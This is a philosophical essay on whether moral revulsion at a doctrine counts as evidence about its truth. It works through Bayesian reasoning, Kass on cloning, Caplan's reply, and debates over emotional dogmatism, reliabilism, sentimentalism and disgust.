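# Whether moral revulsion at a doctrine is evidence for or against its truth

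## What it means for a feeling to be evidence

Moral revulsion is a strong feeling of aversion in which something seems morally wrong or horrifying. It may include disgust, indignation or horror. People often treat it as a reason to reject a doctrine, which is a claim or set of claims that people hold and teach. Whether it is a good reason is a question in moral epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how anyone could know, or reasonably believe, that something is right or wrong.

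Two people can feel revulsion at opposite doctrines. Ruth hears someone argue that a state may sometimes execute a murderer, and she is horrified by the thought of officials killing a bound prisoner on a timetable. Martin hears someone argue that a state may never execute a murderer, and he is horrified by the thought of a man who tortured and killed children living out his days in comfort. Each feels sure that such a horrible doctrine must be false. They cannot both be right, because if one doctrine is false, the other is true.

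Moral revulsion at a doctrine is not proof, but it could still be evidence, just as the testimony of two witnesses who contradict each other is evidence even though one of them must be wrong. Many people hold that revulsion at a doctrine counts against it. Others think the feeling shows something only about the person who has it. Still others suspect that some doctrines horrify people because they are true and people would rather not face them. Choosing among these views requires knowing what it would take for a feeling to be evidence.

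### Revulsion, disgust and intuition

Disgust, the wish to expel or avoid something as foul or contaminating, is a narrower emotion than revulsion. English speakers also use the word for things that are not literally foul, such as tax fraud. Psychologists disagree about whether such talk reports real disgust or is a forceful way of expressing anger. In *Expressions of moral disgust reflect both disgust and anger*, van der Eijk and Columbus (2023) tested three models of people's responses to moral violations, in four studies with 1,608 participants. In one model the language of disgust expressed only anger, and in another disgust and anger were fully separate. The results favoured the third, in which moral disgust has functions of its own but people sometimes use its vocabulary to convey anger. In *Folk Beliefs about the Relationships Anger and Disgust Have With Moral Disapproval*, Piazza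 and Landy (2019) found across seven studies with 826 participants that people understand anger, but not disgust, to be strongly related to moral disapproval. So a person who calls a doctrine disgusting may be angry at it, and an experimenter who makes people queasy with a bad smell is studying only part of moral revulsion.

A person has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true or false to them and they have not inferred it from an argument. *Intuitionism in Ethics* (Bedke 2026) describes a widely held view that intuitions resemble perceptions. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a person can have an intuition without believing it, and the intuition can be mistaken. Most philosophers who hold this view think of intuitions as intellectual, and some intuitions plainly are. For example, it seems obvious that if one outcome is better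 than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. This thought arouses no emotion.

Antti Kauppinen argues that intuitions about substantive moral matters are emotions, since he thinks this most easily explains why they often have an emotional tone and move people to act. On his view, indignation presents an act as unjust much as sight presents an apple as green, and Ruth's horror is her intuition that executions are wrong. The eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price thought instead that people perceive through the understanding that an act is wrong, and that any feeling follows from this perception. On either account, Ruth would be counting the same evidence twice if she offered her horror as confirmation of her intuition.

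### Moral, factual and mixed doctrines

"Human cloning is permissible" is a moral doctrine, which the bioethicist Leon Kass opposed by appealing to repugnance. "Most people are damned" is a factual doctrine about what will happen to people after death, whether or not anyone approves. "Most people are damned, and they deserve it" is partly factual and partly moral.

Many doctrines that look purely moral also rest on factual claims. Bedke describes two people who disagree about whether it is permissible to boil lobsters alive. They may agree that pain is bad and that inflicting it needlessly is wrong, and differ only about whether lobsters feel any. If so, revulsion at the boiling will not help them, since they need information about a lobster's nervous system. A disagreement about capital punishment can instead be moral. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* points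 out, two people may agree that executions have no general deterrent value and still disagree about whether they are ever justified, because one believes that death is the fitting punishment for certain crimes.

A mixed doctrine is false if any part of it is false, so revulsion can give a person reason to doubt the whole without giving her reason to doubt each part. To get from "it would be monstrous to damn most people" to "most people are not damned", she needs a linking premise that connects a moral judgement to a matter of fact. One such premise is "a good God would not do wrong", but it works only if she also believes that a good God decides who is damned.

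### What counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and evidence against the claim if it is less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) expresses the same idea by saying that evidence for a claim makes the claim more probable than it would be otherwise, and evidence against it makes the claim less probable. Evidence need not be an object, since the absence of a suspect's fingerprints from the knife is evidence against his guilt. A feeling can also be evidence if its likelihood depends on whether the claim is true.

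Applying the definition to a doctrine D means comparing how likely Ruth would be to feel revulsion if D were true with how likely she would be to feel it if D were false. The Bayes factor is the first probability divided by the second. Her revulsion is evidence against D if the factor is below 1, evidence for D if it is above 1, and no evidence either way if it is exactly 1. The strength of the feeling does not directly affect the factor. If nearly every unfamiliar doctrine revolts a man, whether true or false, his Bayes factor is close to 1 however strong his revulsion is.

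The factor tells a person how far to change her mind. The rule is easiest to state in odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives it in a form equivalent to this, with R for the revulsion:

P(D given R) / P(not-D given R) = [P(D) / P(not-D)] × [P(R given D) / P(R given not-D)]

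The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor.

A person's final confidence therefore depends on her initial confidence as well as on the evidence. The encyclopedia illustrates this with American mortality figures. A randomly chosen American had a less than 1% chance of dying in 2000. Learning that the person was 75 or older is strong evidence of death, since it multiplies the odds by about ten, but the probability is still only about 8%.

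Some philosophers find this definition of evidence too broad. Achinstein objected that the news that Mark Spitz, the Olympic swimming champion, has gone swimming raises the probability that he has just drowned, though hardly anyone would call it evidence that he has. As the example suggests, showing that revulsion is evidence in this sense establishes very little, because even a Bayes factor of 0.99 would be enough. How far the factor is from 1 matters much more.

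### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of false doctrines and 40% of true ones revolt Ruth. She starts out 50% confident that doctrine D is true, which is odds of 1 to 1. If D revolts her, the Bayes factor is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. Her odds fall to 1 to 2, and her confidence in D falls to 33%.

Now suppose she thinks D over and feels no revulsion. This happens with 60% of true doctrines and only 20% of false ones, so the factor is 3. Her odds rise to 3 to 1 and her confidence to 75%.

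| Ruth's reaction to D | How often, if D is true | How often, if D is false | Bayes factor | Confidence in D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revulsion | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Calm | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |

Anyone who counts revulsion as evidence against a doctrine must also count calm as evidence for it. If Ruth is revolted by a higher percentage of false doctrines than of true ones, she must be calm about a higher percentage of true doctrines than of false ones, because she is either revolted by a doctrine or calm about it.

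Yudkowsky (2007) derives the more general rule behind this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A person's present confidence must equal the weighted average of the confidence she might have after seeing the evidence, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Ruth has a 60% chance of feeling revulsion and ending at 33%, and a 40% chance of staying calm and ending at 75%. The weighted average is 50%, where she began.

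Yudkowsky illustrates how people break the rule with an example from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a woman's fear in prison as proof of her guilt, but they also took a lack of fear as proof, because they believed witches put on a bold front.

People can easily treat both revulsion and its absence as support for the same view. A preacher might tell his congregation that their horror at a heresy shows it is false, and that anyone who feels no horror has a conscience the heresy has already dulled. The heretic might reply that their horror shows the doctrine is an uncomfortable truth, and that calm shows it is obvious once people get used to it. Neither allows any reaction to count against his view. Some consciences may well be dulled, but the preacher has to allow for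 this when he interprets horror as well as calm. If false doctrines leave his congregation calm as often as true ones do, they also revolt it as often, so neither reaction is evidence of whether a doctrine is true.

The rule determines which way calm should move a person's confidence, but not how far. Suppose Martin is harder to shock, so that only 8% of false doctrines and 4% of true ones revolt him. Revulsion halves his odds, as it does Ruth's, but calm takes him only from 50% to about 51%, because he stays calm about almost every doctrine, true or false. Calm counts as evidence only if the person has understood the doctrine, so someone who has never thought about D has no evidence from their lack of revulsion.

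### Probabilities for moral claims

Ruth's 50% probability that cloning is permissible is her degree of confidence in that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls degrees of confidence credences, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. A pupil who does not know whether 1,001 is prime can sensibly be half sure that it is, although it is 7 × 11 × 13 and chance plays no part. Ruth can be unsure about cloning in the same way, even if, as many philosophers think, basic moral truths could not have been otherwise.

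Her 80% and 40% are harder to establish, because nobody has a list of doctrines correctly marked true and false on which she could test her reactions. She has to estimate the two rates using moral judgements she already trusts, and a person who trusts different judgements will arrive at different rates. People also start with different degrees of confidence in D. With a Bayes factor of 0.5, someone who begins 90% sure of D ends about 82% sure, while someone who begins 10% sure ends about 5% sure. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, and they still disagree. Bayesians disagree about how much freedom people have in choosing their starting credences. Some permit any coherent set, and others also require freedom from bias.

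Further information can also weaken or remove the support that a feeling or observation would otherwise give. Such information is called a defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on evidence gives the example of a man who tells you that his name is Fritz. Learning that he is a pathological liar would undercut his testimony, while hearing from a credible witness that his name is Leopold would rebut it.

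Suppose Ruth learns that the hall where she heard about D smelled foul, and that foul smells make her recoil from whatever she hears. Her reaction was then incidental disgust, meaning disgust caused by something unrelated to what she was judging. She was about as likely to feel it whether D is true or false, so its Bayes factor moves close to 1. A strong argument for D would instead leave that factor at 0.5 and add a second factor, greater than 1, in favor of D. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If Ruth then learns that the smell began after she left, her revulsion regains its weight.

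### Sincere, understandable, fitting, true

People who argue about revulsion often confuse four questions: whether the feeling is sincere, whether it is understandable, whether it is fitting, and whether the doctrine is true.

Suppose that a murderer killed Martin's sister, and that Martin is horrified by the doctrine that states may never execute murderers. His horror is clearly sincere, but its sincerity establishes only that he feels it. Sympathy for him can mislead us, because the loss that makes his horror understandable would probably produce it whether the doctrine were true or false, and so may weaken it as evidence. Martin need not be unreasonable if he turns out to be wrong, since a person can respond sensibly to misleading evidence.

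An emotion is fitting when its object really has the quality that the emotion attributes to it, as when someone feels indignation at a real wrong. According to a review of *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold that a thing is disgusting only if disgust at it is correct or merited, so it is not enough that the thing makes people feel disgust. Whether an emotion is fitting is also separate from whether it is decent to feel it. A racist joke can be funny, so that amusement fits it, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. Yao recounts D'Arms and Jacobson's warning in 2000 against the "moralistic fallacy" of inferring that an emotion is accurate because it is morally right to feel it. Ruth might be callous if she felt no revulsion at a doctrine, but the doctrine might still be true.

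For a moral doctrine, fittingness and truth are closely tied. If Ruth's horror at executions is fitting because executions are wrong, then the doctrine that states may carry them out is false. But she cannot use the fittingness of her horror as a premise, because she would have to know that executions are wrong before she could call it fitting. Factual doctrines have no such tie. Horror is a fitting response to the claim that plague killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the claim is true.

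Some philosophers doubt that there are moral facts for a moral doctrine to match. A. J. Ayer held that moral language merely expresses emotion, as "a peculiar tone of horror" does, so a moral doctrine is neither true nor false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* adds that someone who accepts this can still think some moral feelings more reasonable than others in given circumstances. Other philosophers who share Ayer's doubt use "true" in a thinner sense, in which calling a moral doctrine true amounts to endorsing it. For them, the question is whether revulsion should make a person less willing to endorse the doctrine.

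## The case that revulsion counts against a doctrine

Revulsion counts against a doctrine only if false doctrines provoke it more often than true ones do. People who trust the feeling have given several explanations of why they would, and the best known comes from an argument about cloning.

### Kass on human cloning

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1997) urged a ban on human cloning soon after the world learned of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. He observed that people of every kind, including atheists, scientists and Dolly's creator, called the prospect offensive, grotesque or revolting. They recoiled from the thought of a woman giving birth to a genetic copy of herself, or of parents conceiving an exact replacement for a dead child. Most of them could not explain their revulsion, and Kass did not think they needed to.

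Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. But in crucial cases, he thinks, the feeling expresses a "deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape or murder. He says that nobody finds a person's horror at these things suspect because she cannot fully justify it, and that if anything we distrust people who try to explain the horror away, for example by treating incest as a matter of genetic risk. He puts cloning in the same class. He thinks it repels people because they feel "immediately and without argument" that it violates things they rightly hold dear, not because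 it is new.

The comparison is useful in one respect. If genetic risk were the only objection to incest, incest would be acceptable after a vasectomy, and hardly anyone thinks it is. People's confidence that incest is wrong goes beyond the arguments they can give for it, and if they gave up every moral belief like that, they would have few left.

Kass argues for the stronger conclusion that horror is the only fitting response to pollution and perversion and, conversely, that widespread horror is "prima facie evidence of foulness and violation", meaning evidence that stands until someone rebuts it. But even if people respond with horror to every real violation, their horror is evidence of a violation only if they respond that way less often to things that violate nothing. His examples cannot show that they do, because they are all practices that he and his readers already believe to be wrong.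 At most, the examples suggest that serious wrongs seldom fail to repel people. To find out how often innocent things also repel people, he would have to look at things that once repelled people and no longer do, which he mentions only in passing.

Some of the examples also test the claim better than others. A murderer takes someone's life against his will, which is already most of an argument against murder, so the case doesn't rest on revulsion alone. Consensual incest and the mutilation of corpses are better tests, but a sceptic is also most likely to question the revulsion in those cases.

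Kass also thinks reason can articulate part of the horror, and he argues that cloning would confuse the clone's identity, turn procreation into manufacture, and give the cloner a kind of despotic power over the cloned. He uses revulsion mainly to settle who has to argue, placing the burden "entirely" on those who would dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition. A modest piece of evidence can't justify putting the whole burden on one side. If Ruth's revulsion at cloning only halved her odds that it is permissible, she would still have good reason to hear both sides.

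### Caplan's reply

The economist Bryan Caplan rejects Kass's argument in *How Wise Is Repugnance* (Econlib, 2009), even though he is an ethical intuitionist who thinks moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases. He starts from the concession that people sometimes do well to accept what once repelled them. His own long list of examples includes vaccination, dissection, religious toleration, caesarean sections, interracial marriage and the amputation of gangrenous tissue. Caplan still feels faint when he looks at a syringe, but if he thinks he needs an injection, he tries to calm down and get it. He objects to relying on repugnance because he considers it "habitually unreliable", not because it is imperfect.

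Caplan would discount repugnance under four conditions: when the thing is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the insides of the body, when other people encourage the feeling, and when people easily get used to the thing. In vitro fertilisation sounds repugnant when described clinically, but much less so to anyone who has met the parents and the baby. He argues that human cloning meets all four conditions.

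It fits them less well than he suggests. Most of what Kass lists concerns family relations, such as a mother who is also her daughter's twin, and these would be just as strange if the procedure were bloodless. The fact that people encouraged a revulsion proves little either way, since abolitionists encouraged revulsion at slavery. On adjustment, a reader objected beneath the post that soldiers in the Second World War got used to committing atrocities. Caplan had already partly allowed for this. He grants that exposure dulls almost any bad feeling, but he gives weight to quick adjustment because he thinks it often comes from learning that the thing is less bad than it seemed. The couple with the baby have learned something of that kind, unlike the soldiers.

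Even with these repairs to his list, Kass needs something besides the feeling itself to pick out the crucial cases, because people also recoil from syringes immediately and without argument.

### Emotions as experiences of value

Kass does not explain how a feeling could carry moral knowledge, but philosophers of emotion have tried to. Deonna and Teroni's *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* (2025) describes a dominant view on which emotions are experiences of value. Fear is an experience of threat, amusement of the funny, and indignation of injustice. A person can have these experiences without first having the matching concept, so a child can be angry at unfair treatment before she knows the word "unfair". Christine Tappolet, Sabine Döring, Adam Pelser and Robert Roberts all defend versions of this view.

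In *Emotion and Perception*, Tappolet (2016) compares emotions to sense experiences. Neither is under direct voluntary control. Both can persist even when a person knows better. Someone can fear a tiger that she knows is behind iron bars, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Both vary in degree with their objects, so intense fear may suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. Both can also be correct or incorrect. A person who sees a poppy as blue has some justification for believing it is blue, without inferring this from anything else. Likewise, a person who feels indignation at an act has some justification for believing that the act is wrong.

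An emotion can respond to something a person believes, remembers or imagines, so someone can feel revulsion at a doctrine without being able to see it. Philosophers call that belief, memory or imagining the emotion's cognitive base. Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, suggests that imagining pushing someone off a bridge to save five others might be the base of a sort of moral revulsion. Similarly, Ruth pictures officials killing a bound prisoner, and her horror presents the killing as wrong. Her evidence against the doctrine can therefore be no better than the picture. If she is imagining a botched execution, her horror bears on botched executions, and a defender of capital punishment can fairly ask her to imagine a different one.

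Someone who feels indignation at something plausibly sees it as wrong, while someone who feels disgust may see it only as foul. If so, disgust at a doctrine counts against it only given a further premise that links foulness to wrongness. Some critics also think disgust merely follows a moral judgement that the person has already made.

Tappolet admits that emotions also differ from sight in having no sense organ and in depending on moods, plans and upbringing. She replies that perception, broadly understood, is just awareness of things and their qualities, and that it matters little whether emotions are called perceptions. But culture shapes what makes people indignant much more than it shapes what colours they see, and this difference does affect the value of emotions as evidence. An acquired response need not be a bad one. Pelser, in *Emotion, evaluative perception, and epistemic goods*,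 points out that sense perceptions can also be either original or acquired, and a wine taster's palate is better for its training. But if Martin's upbringing taught him what to be indignant about, his indignation is only as trustworthy as that upbringing.

### Dogmatism and reliabilism about emotion

Even if emotions are experiences of value, we still need to explain why having one should justify a belief. Deonna and Teroni distinguish two answers, which have different requirements.

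Emotional dogmatism holds that an emotional experience can justify a belief by itself, unless the person has a defeater. If Sam sees a dog with big teeth and erratic behaviour, and in fearing it experiences it as a threat, he is justified in believing that it is a threat unless, for example, he knows he has just taken a hallucinogen. The view requires that the emotion be an experience of the value, and that it not rest on an earlier judgement or impression of the same value, since that earlier state would then justify the belief. It also has trouble with people who lack self-knowledge. An irascible man who attends anger management classes knows that he should not trust his sense of having been insulted. An equally irascible man who angrily refuses to attend does not know this, and it would be odd if refusing made him better justified in believing that he had been insulted.

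Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the person can tell that it does. Deonna and Teroni call the general approach externalism. On this view, an emotion justifies a judgement only if judgements formed in that way are mostly true, but frightened people often see threats that are not there. Deonna and Teroni therefore think that reliable emotional judgement usually takes vigilance. If a child tells you that you look old, you may get angry, but you can stop yourself from concluding that the child has insulted you.

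How often a person's revulsion is right depends on how many of the doctrines she meets are false, but its Bayes factor does not. Ruth is revolted by 80% of false doctrines and 40% of true ones. If half the doctrines she meets are false, her revulsion is right two thirds of the time. If she lives among cranks and 90% are false, it is right about 95% of the time. If she lives among sages and only 10% are false, it is right about 18% of the time. The Bayes factor is 0.5 in all three cases because her sensitivity is the same. A reliabilist who looks only at how often her revulsion is right might say that she should trust it among the cranks and ignore it among the sages. A Bayesian would say that it should halve her odds that a doctrine is true in either place, although she should start with higher odds for what the sages teach.

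Dogmatism fits the probabilistic picture differently. It allows Ruth to trust her horror before she has estimated how often it misleads her. If she later learns that true and false doctrines revolt her equally often, that discovery is a defeater, and she should stop trusting her horror.

### Whether the feeling itself can justify

Harrison (2020), in *The prospects of emotional dogmatism*, argues that what an emotion feels like cannot be what enables it to justify a belief. In one of her cases, a job candidate seems dishonest to an interviewer who has a bad feeling about the candidate because of a prejudice against women that she does not know she has. Dogmatism seems to imply that the interviewer has some justification for thinking the candidate dishonest.

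A dogmatist can accept this and add that the justification is slight and easily defeated. Harrison replies with the case of a woman who joins a community of racists because she badly wants to fit in. She listens to their propaganda until people of certain ethnic groups habitually seem suspicious to her. While she remembers why she acquired these reactions, the memory defeats any justification they provide. Years later she has forgotten, and nothing defeats that justification. Dogmatism implies that forgetting has made her justified, which is very hard to believe. The wickedness of racism is not the only problem, because the same difficulty arises in an innocent case. Harrison describes someone with a strong desire to be liked who feels joy whenever anybody remembers her name, long after forgetting that the reaction began as wishful thinking.

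Dogmatists might tighten the conditions by requiring, as Elijah Chudnoff's theory of perception suggests, that the experience also seem to make the person aware of whatever makes the belief true. Harrison asks what that would be for a belief about value. If it is the value itself, the condition excludes nobody, because it already seems to the interviewer that she is aware of the candidate's duplicity. If it is the ordinary facts underlying the value, such as an evasive answer or a shifting gaze, the condition excludes too much, because people often find a painting beautiful or a situation funny without being aware of all the features that make it so. Relaxing the condition to allow vague awareness lets the interviewer meet it, since she can always say that there is just something about the candidate.

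This last step is awkward for Kass, because his crucial cases are those in which people cannot fully say what horrifies them. A man whose community raised him to feel horror at interracial marriage may also feel, immediately and without argument, that such a marriage violates something he rightly holds dear. He may be blameless if nobody has given him reason to doubt this, but his horror is still poor evidence, because his upbringing would have produced it whether or not such marriages were wrong.

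Harrison rejects four versions of dogmatism but does not claim to have refuted every possible one. She leaves open whether an emotion can pass on justification that comes from elsewhere, for instance from a person's skill in recognising dishonest behaviour. She observes that the skill would then seem to provide most of the justification.

### Intuitionism and seemings

An intuitionist can agree with much of this, because her evidence against the doctrine is that it seems wrong, and she can have that evidence without feeling revulsion. Michael Huemer defends the principle that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubt, and he applies this principle to ethics. Robert Audi holds that some moral principles are self-evident, meaning that adequately understanding them is enough to justify believing them, even if they are not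 obvious to everyone.

Cases in which people's feelings do not match what seems wrong to them favour the intuitionist. A judge who has spent thirty years in a criminal court may feel almost nothing on reading about another murder, yet the murder seems as wrong to her as ever, and it would be strange to tell her that she has lost her evidence. Caplan, by contrast, feels faint at the syringe, but vaccination does not seem wrong to him, and his faintness gives him no reason to think that it is. For the intuitionist, revulsion at a doctrine is at most a sign that the doctrine seems wrong, and is useful mainly to someone who has not yet noticed that it does.

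Harrison's objection still applies if we appeal to seemings instead of feelings, because a calm seeming can also have a bad source. In one of Cowan's examples, Sherlock reasons badly and concludes without justification that a suspect, Melanie, has lied about her alibi. Given his general experience of crime, it then seems to him that she is guilty. He feels no emotion, but the seeming still does not justify his belief. According to Harrison, Huemer thinks a bad origin matters only if the person is aware of it. Huemer has also proposed that a belief is justified only if the person had adequate grounds when she first adopted it. This proposal deals well with an old belief whose bad origin its holder has forgotten. Harrison replies that it does not cover the woman among the racists, because she has a new reaction and forms a new belief each time she meets someone.

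Intuitionists also have to explain where moral seemings come from. Cowan thinks the emotional view has an advantage here, because everyone agrees that people have emotions, while it is controversial whether they have a special faculty of rational insight.

### Sentimentalism

Sentimentalists tie wrongness more closely to feeling. David Hume asked his readers to consider a wilful murder and look for the fact in it that they call vice. He said they would find motives, thoughts and actions, but no vice until they turned to their own feeling of disapproval. For Hume, the feeling has to arise when a person considers the matter generally, apart from her own interests, so an act isn't wrong just because she happens to dislike it. Many later sentimentalists say that an act is wrong if disapproval of it would be fitting.

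If that is right, fitting disapproval guarantees that an act is wrong. But Ruth cannot tell from her disapproval alone whether it is fitting, so the feeling itself is still evidence that can mislead her. A cruder theory, on which "wrong" just means "disapproved of by me", would remove this uncertainty, but then Ruth and Martin would both be right about capital punishment and would not be disagreeing.

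Defining wrongness as what it is fitting to disapprove of may even make the feeling worse evidence. Brogaard and Chudnoff's *Against Emotional Dogmatism* (2016) rejects the dogmatist view partly on this ground. As Harrison explains it, they argue that a thing has a value only if it merits a certain emotion, so an emotion that made someone aware of the value would have to present itself as merited, which they think no emotion does. Harrison does not rely on the argument, since some philosophers believe that emotions do feel merited. Introspection is unlikely to settle the question, because many angry people would say their anger feels deserved whether or not it is.

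*Kaebnick on Leon Kass's Humean Morality* (2008), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, discusses Gregory Kaebnick's Humean reading of Kass. Both men defend the place of emotion in moral judgement. But Kass thinks horror fits cloning because cloning is a perversion, whereas a sentimentalist would say cloning is a perversion because horror fits it. Kass therefore cannot rely on the sentimentalist's tight connection between horror and perversion, and has to treat horror as evidence of something independent of it.

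### Brady's objection

Michael Brady's objection applies to anyone who counts the emotion itself as evidence. If someone asks why you think a ball is green, it is usually enough to answer that you see it. But if they ask why you think a remark was offensive, it is not enough to answer that it made you angry. They will ask why it did, and you will have to describe the remark, the tone and the context. An emotion needs reasons of its own, and these appear to be your reasons for the judgement too. Ruth would say that executions are wrong because officials kill a helpless person on a timetable. Her horror at this seems to give her no further reason. Deonna and Teroni compare an emotion on this view to a messenger, who delivers the news and whatever evidence the senders had for it but contributes no evidence of her own.

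Brady connects this with attention. According to a 2016 summary of his book *Emotional Insight* on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, emotions capture and hold attention, and so move people to look for reasons to think that things are or are not as they emotionally appear. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that people who are afraid normally feel a need for justification and look for facts, rather than inferring from their fear that they are in danger.

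In defense of emotional evidence, Pelser replies that giving reasons may be a way of sharing an experience. A person who wants to convince someone that it is raining points out of the window, but her own belief may still rest only on seeing the rain. Ruth might describe the prisoner for the same purpose. Tappolet, who reports this reply, adds that people can ask for reasons because values depend on ordinary facts. A dog is fearsome because of its teeth and temper, so these are reasons to fear it. She concludes that an emotion can still give a modest initial justification, and can be accurate before anyone has established that it is justified. That is true, but an accurate emotion does not help Ruth until she has some reason to think it is accurate.

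Cowan concedes more to Brady, and his reply is stronger for it. He grants that an emotion justifies nothing if its base is bad. In his example, James tells colleagues intimate details about his partner at a Christmas party and is then overcome with guilt. If James falsely and unreasonably believed that he had told them, his guilt would not justify him in thinking he had done wrong. But when his belief is sound, Cowan argues, the guilt adds something. James believes only that he revealed facts his partner wanted private, and his guilt may be the first thing to support the further claim that this was wrong. An emotion could thus depend on its base and still generate new justification. Hutton reaches a similar position in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, where he holds that perceptions shaped by emotions can justify moral beliefs only if those emotions are themselves justified.

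Deonna and Teroni suggest why we might need a feeling to get from facts to values. Stepping on someone's foot, reading her private emails and ignoring her at work have little in common physically, yet all of them can be offences. Perhaps people learn to group such acts together because they respond to them with anger. If so, we can test whether someone's anger is a response to an offence by seeing how it changes with the circumstances. If Jane is angry at a man for stepping on her foot, she should also be angry if he had pushed her instead, and she should calm down on learning that it was an accident. Ruth can test her horror the same way by asking whether she would still feel it if the prisoner were certainly guilty or the method were painless. If she would not feel it without the gurney and the straps, she is responding to the equipment.

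It is doubtful, however, that any of this gives revulsion an advantage over a calm judgement. Cowan allows that a moral judgement might arise just as easily from the facts and a person's background commitments, unless the way an emotion feels can itself justify a judgement. Harrison's cases are strong evidence that it cannot. The remaining defence is the reliabilist one, that people who feel horror at a doctrine may be responding accurately to features of it that they have not yet identified. Revulsion would then be strongest as evidence before they identify those features, and weaker as they come to understand them. Kass could answer that in the crucial cases people never fully work out what they are responding to. That may be so for incest, but a doctrine is stated in words, so someone who is revolted by it can usually find the sentence she objects to and ask whether it is true.

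How well she does this may depend on which emotion she feels. Tappolet notes that fear and anger tend to hold attention on their object, while disgust often turns it away. An indignant reader is therefore likely to keep looking for what is wrong with a doctrine, while a disgusted reader is likely to stop reading. Brady warns that the indignant reader also has a problem, because people who feel a need to find reasons for their emotions tend to find them.

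## The case that revulsion shows nothing about truth

Suppose Ruth is horrified by executions and judges them to be wrong. If the judgement caused the horror, the horror gives her no further reason to accept the judgement. If the horror caused the judgement, she has to ask what causes such feelings, and the answer may have nothing to do with right and wrong. Either way, it seems, she should give the horror no weight as evidence.

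The two halves of this dilemma come from different philosophers, both writing specifically about disgust. Joshua May argues in *Repugnance as Performance Error* (2016) that disgust usually follows a moral judgement and has very little influence on it. Daniel Kelly argues in *Yuck!* (2011) that nobody should base a moral judgement on disgust, because it evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites. May thinks the two challenges work best together.

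### Disgust as a result of judgement

May begins with opposition to human cloning, which Kass had attributed to repugnance. People may oppose cloning mainly because they fear it or think it harmful or unfair, and their disgust may come afterwards. If so, May argues, nobody can cite the disgust as evidence that cloning is wrong, because it shows only that the person already thinks so. Once Ruth has taken account of her judgement, her horror is equally likely whether the judgement is correct or mistaken, so its Bayes factor is 1. Similarly, when a doctor tells a patient that a scan looks bad, the doctor's worried look adds no further evidence about the patient's condition.

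Psychologists have some evidence that judging an act wrong can cause disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe an experiment in which people who had read about a moral violation were more likely to complete fragments such as REVOL_ING as "revolting" rather than "revolving", and to choose a cleaning product when offered a gift.

In another experiment, Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) gave people stories in which a character could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. The best predictor of a participant's answer was their belief about which choice would do less harm. If feelings drive moral judgement, the answer should have depended instead on whether the participant felt more disgust or more sympathy.

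### Disgust as a source of judgement

Kelly's argument starts from the origins of disgust, for which psychologists have two main theories. One is that disgust developed from the gape with which newborn babies and rats expel bitter substances that may be poisonous. The other is that it evolved to help people avoid infection. Either theory can explain how disgust came to play a part in morality. If the infection theory is right, for example, people may condemn necrophilia, even when it harms nobody, because it makes them think of touching a diseased corpse.

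Besong, in *Being Appropriately Disgusted*, finds two arguments in Kelly's book. According to one, the content argument, disgust responds to signs of poisons and parasites. Because people also quickly learn from one another what to find disgusting, the response became attached to breaches of social norms and to ethnic boundaries, but it never became sensitive to moral facts. If this is right, a doctrine can disgust people merely because outsiders hold it, whether or not the doctrine is true.

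According to the unreliability argument, disgust is a poor guide even to poison. Refusing a safe meal does much less harm than eating a deadly one, so disgust produces many false alarms. Kelly concludes that "repugnance is simply irrelevant to moral justification".

False alarms alone cannot establish this conclusion. Among the sages, Ruth's revulsion would usually be mistaken, but it would still halve her odds that a doctrine is true. Similarly, if disgust were merely oversensitive to wrongdoing, it would still be weak evidence of wrongdoing. Kelly needs the content argument to show that it is no evidence at all.

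The content argument relies heavily on origins. Besong objects that people can properly put an evolved capacity to a new use, as Kelly does in doing philosophy, which nobody's brain evolved to do. *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May 2019) gives an example of how a poor origin can be overcome. A parent punishes a child whenever the child makes the parent angry. This will still teach the child a good deal about right and wrong if the parent generally gets angry when people lie, cheat, steal or hit each other. Disgust might likewise have begun as a defence against poison and become a fair moral guide in someone who has learned to feel it mainly at wrongs. Whether it has depends on the person's present reactions, and the history of the species cannot settle it.

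Besong also objects that Kelly's argument proves too much. We cannot tell by introspection which of our moral beliefs disgust has influenced, so if its influence is both corrupting and widespread, we should distrust all of them. He compares this to learning that scientists have planted false memories among your real ones without telling you which are which. Kelly could accept this unwelcome conclusion, but he need not, because disgust may have less influence than Besong assumes.

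Besong describes a case in which disgust seems to justify a moral belief. Ed and his wife enjoy a water balloon fight, and later that day he throws balloons filled with urine at her, which revolts her. Ed wrongs her, and Besong thinks our disgust helps justify our belief that he does. But her disgust is part of what makes the act wrong. An observer with no sense of smell and no squeamishness could work out that Ed had wronged her, provided he knew how she would feel. Her revulsion is therefore morally relevant, but the example doesn't show that the observer's revulsion is evidence.

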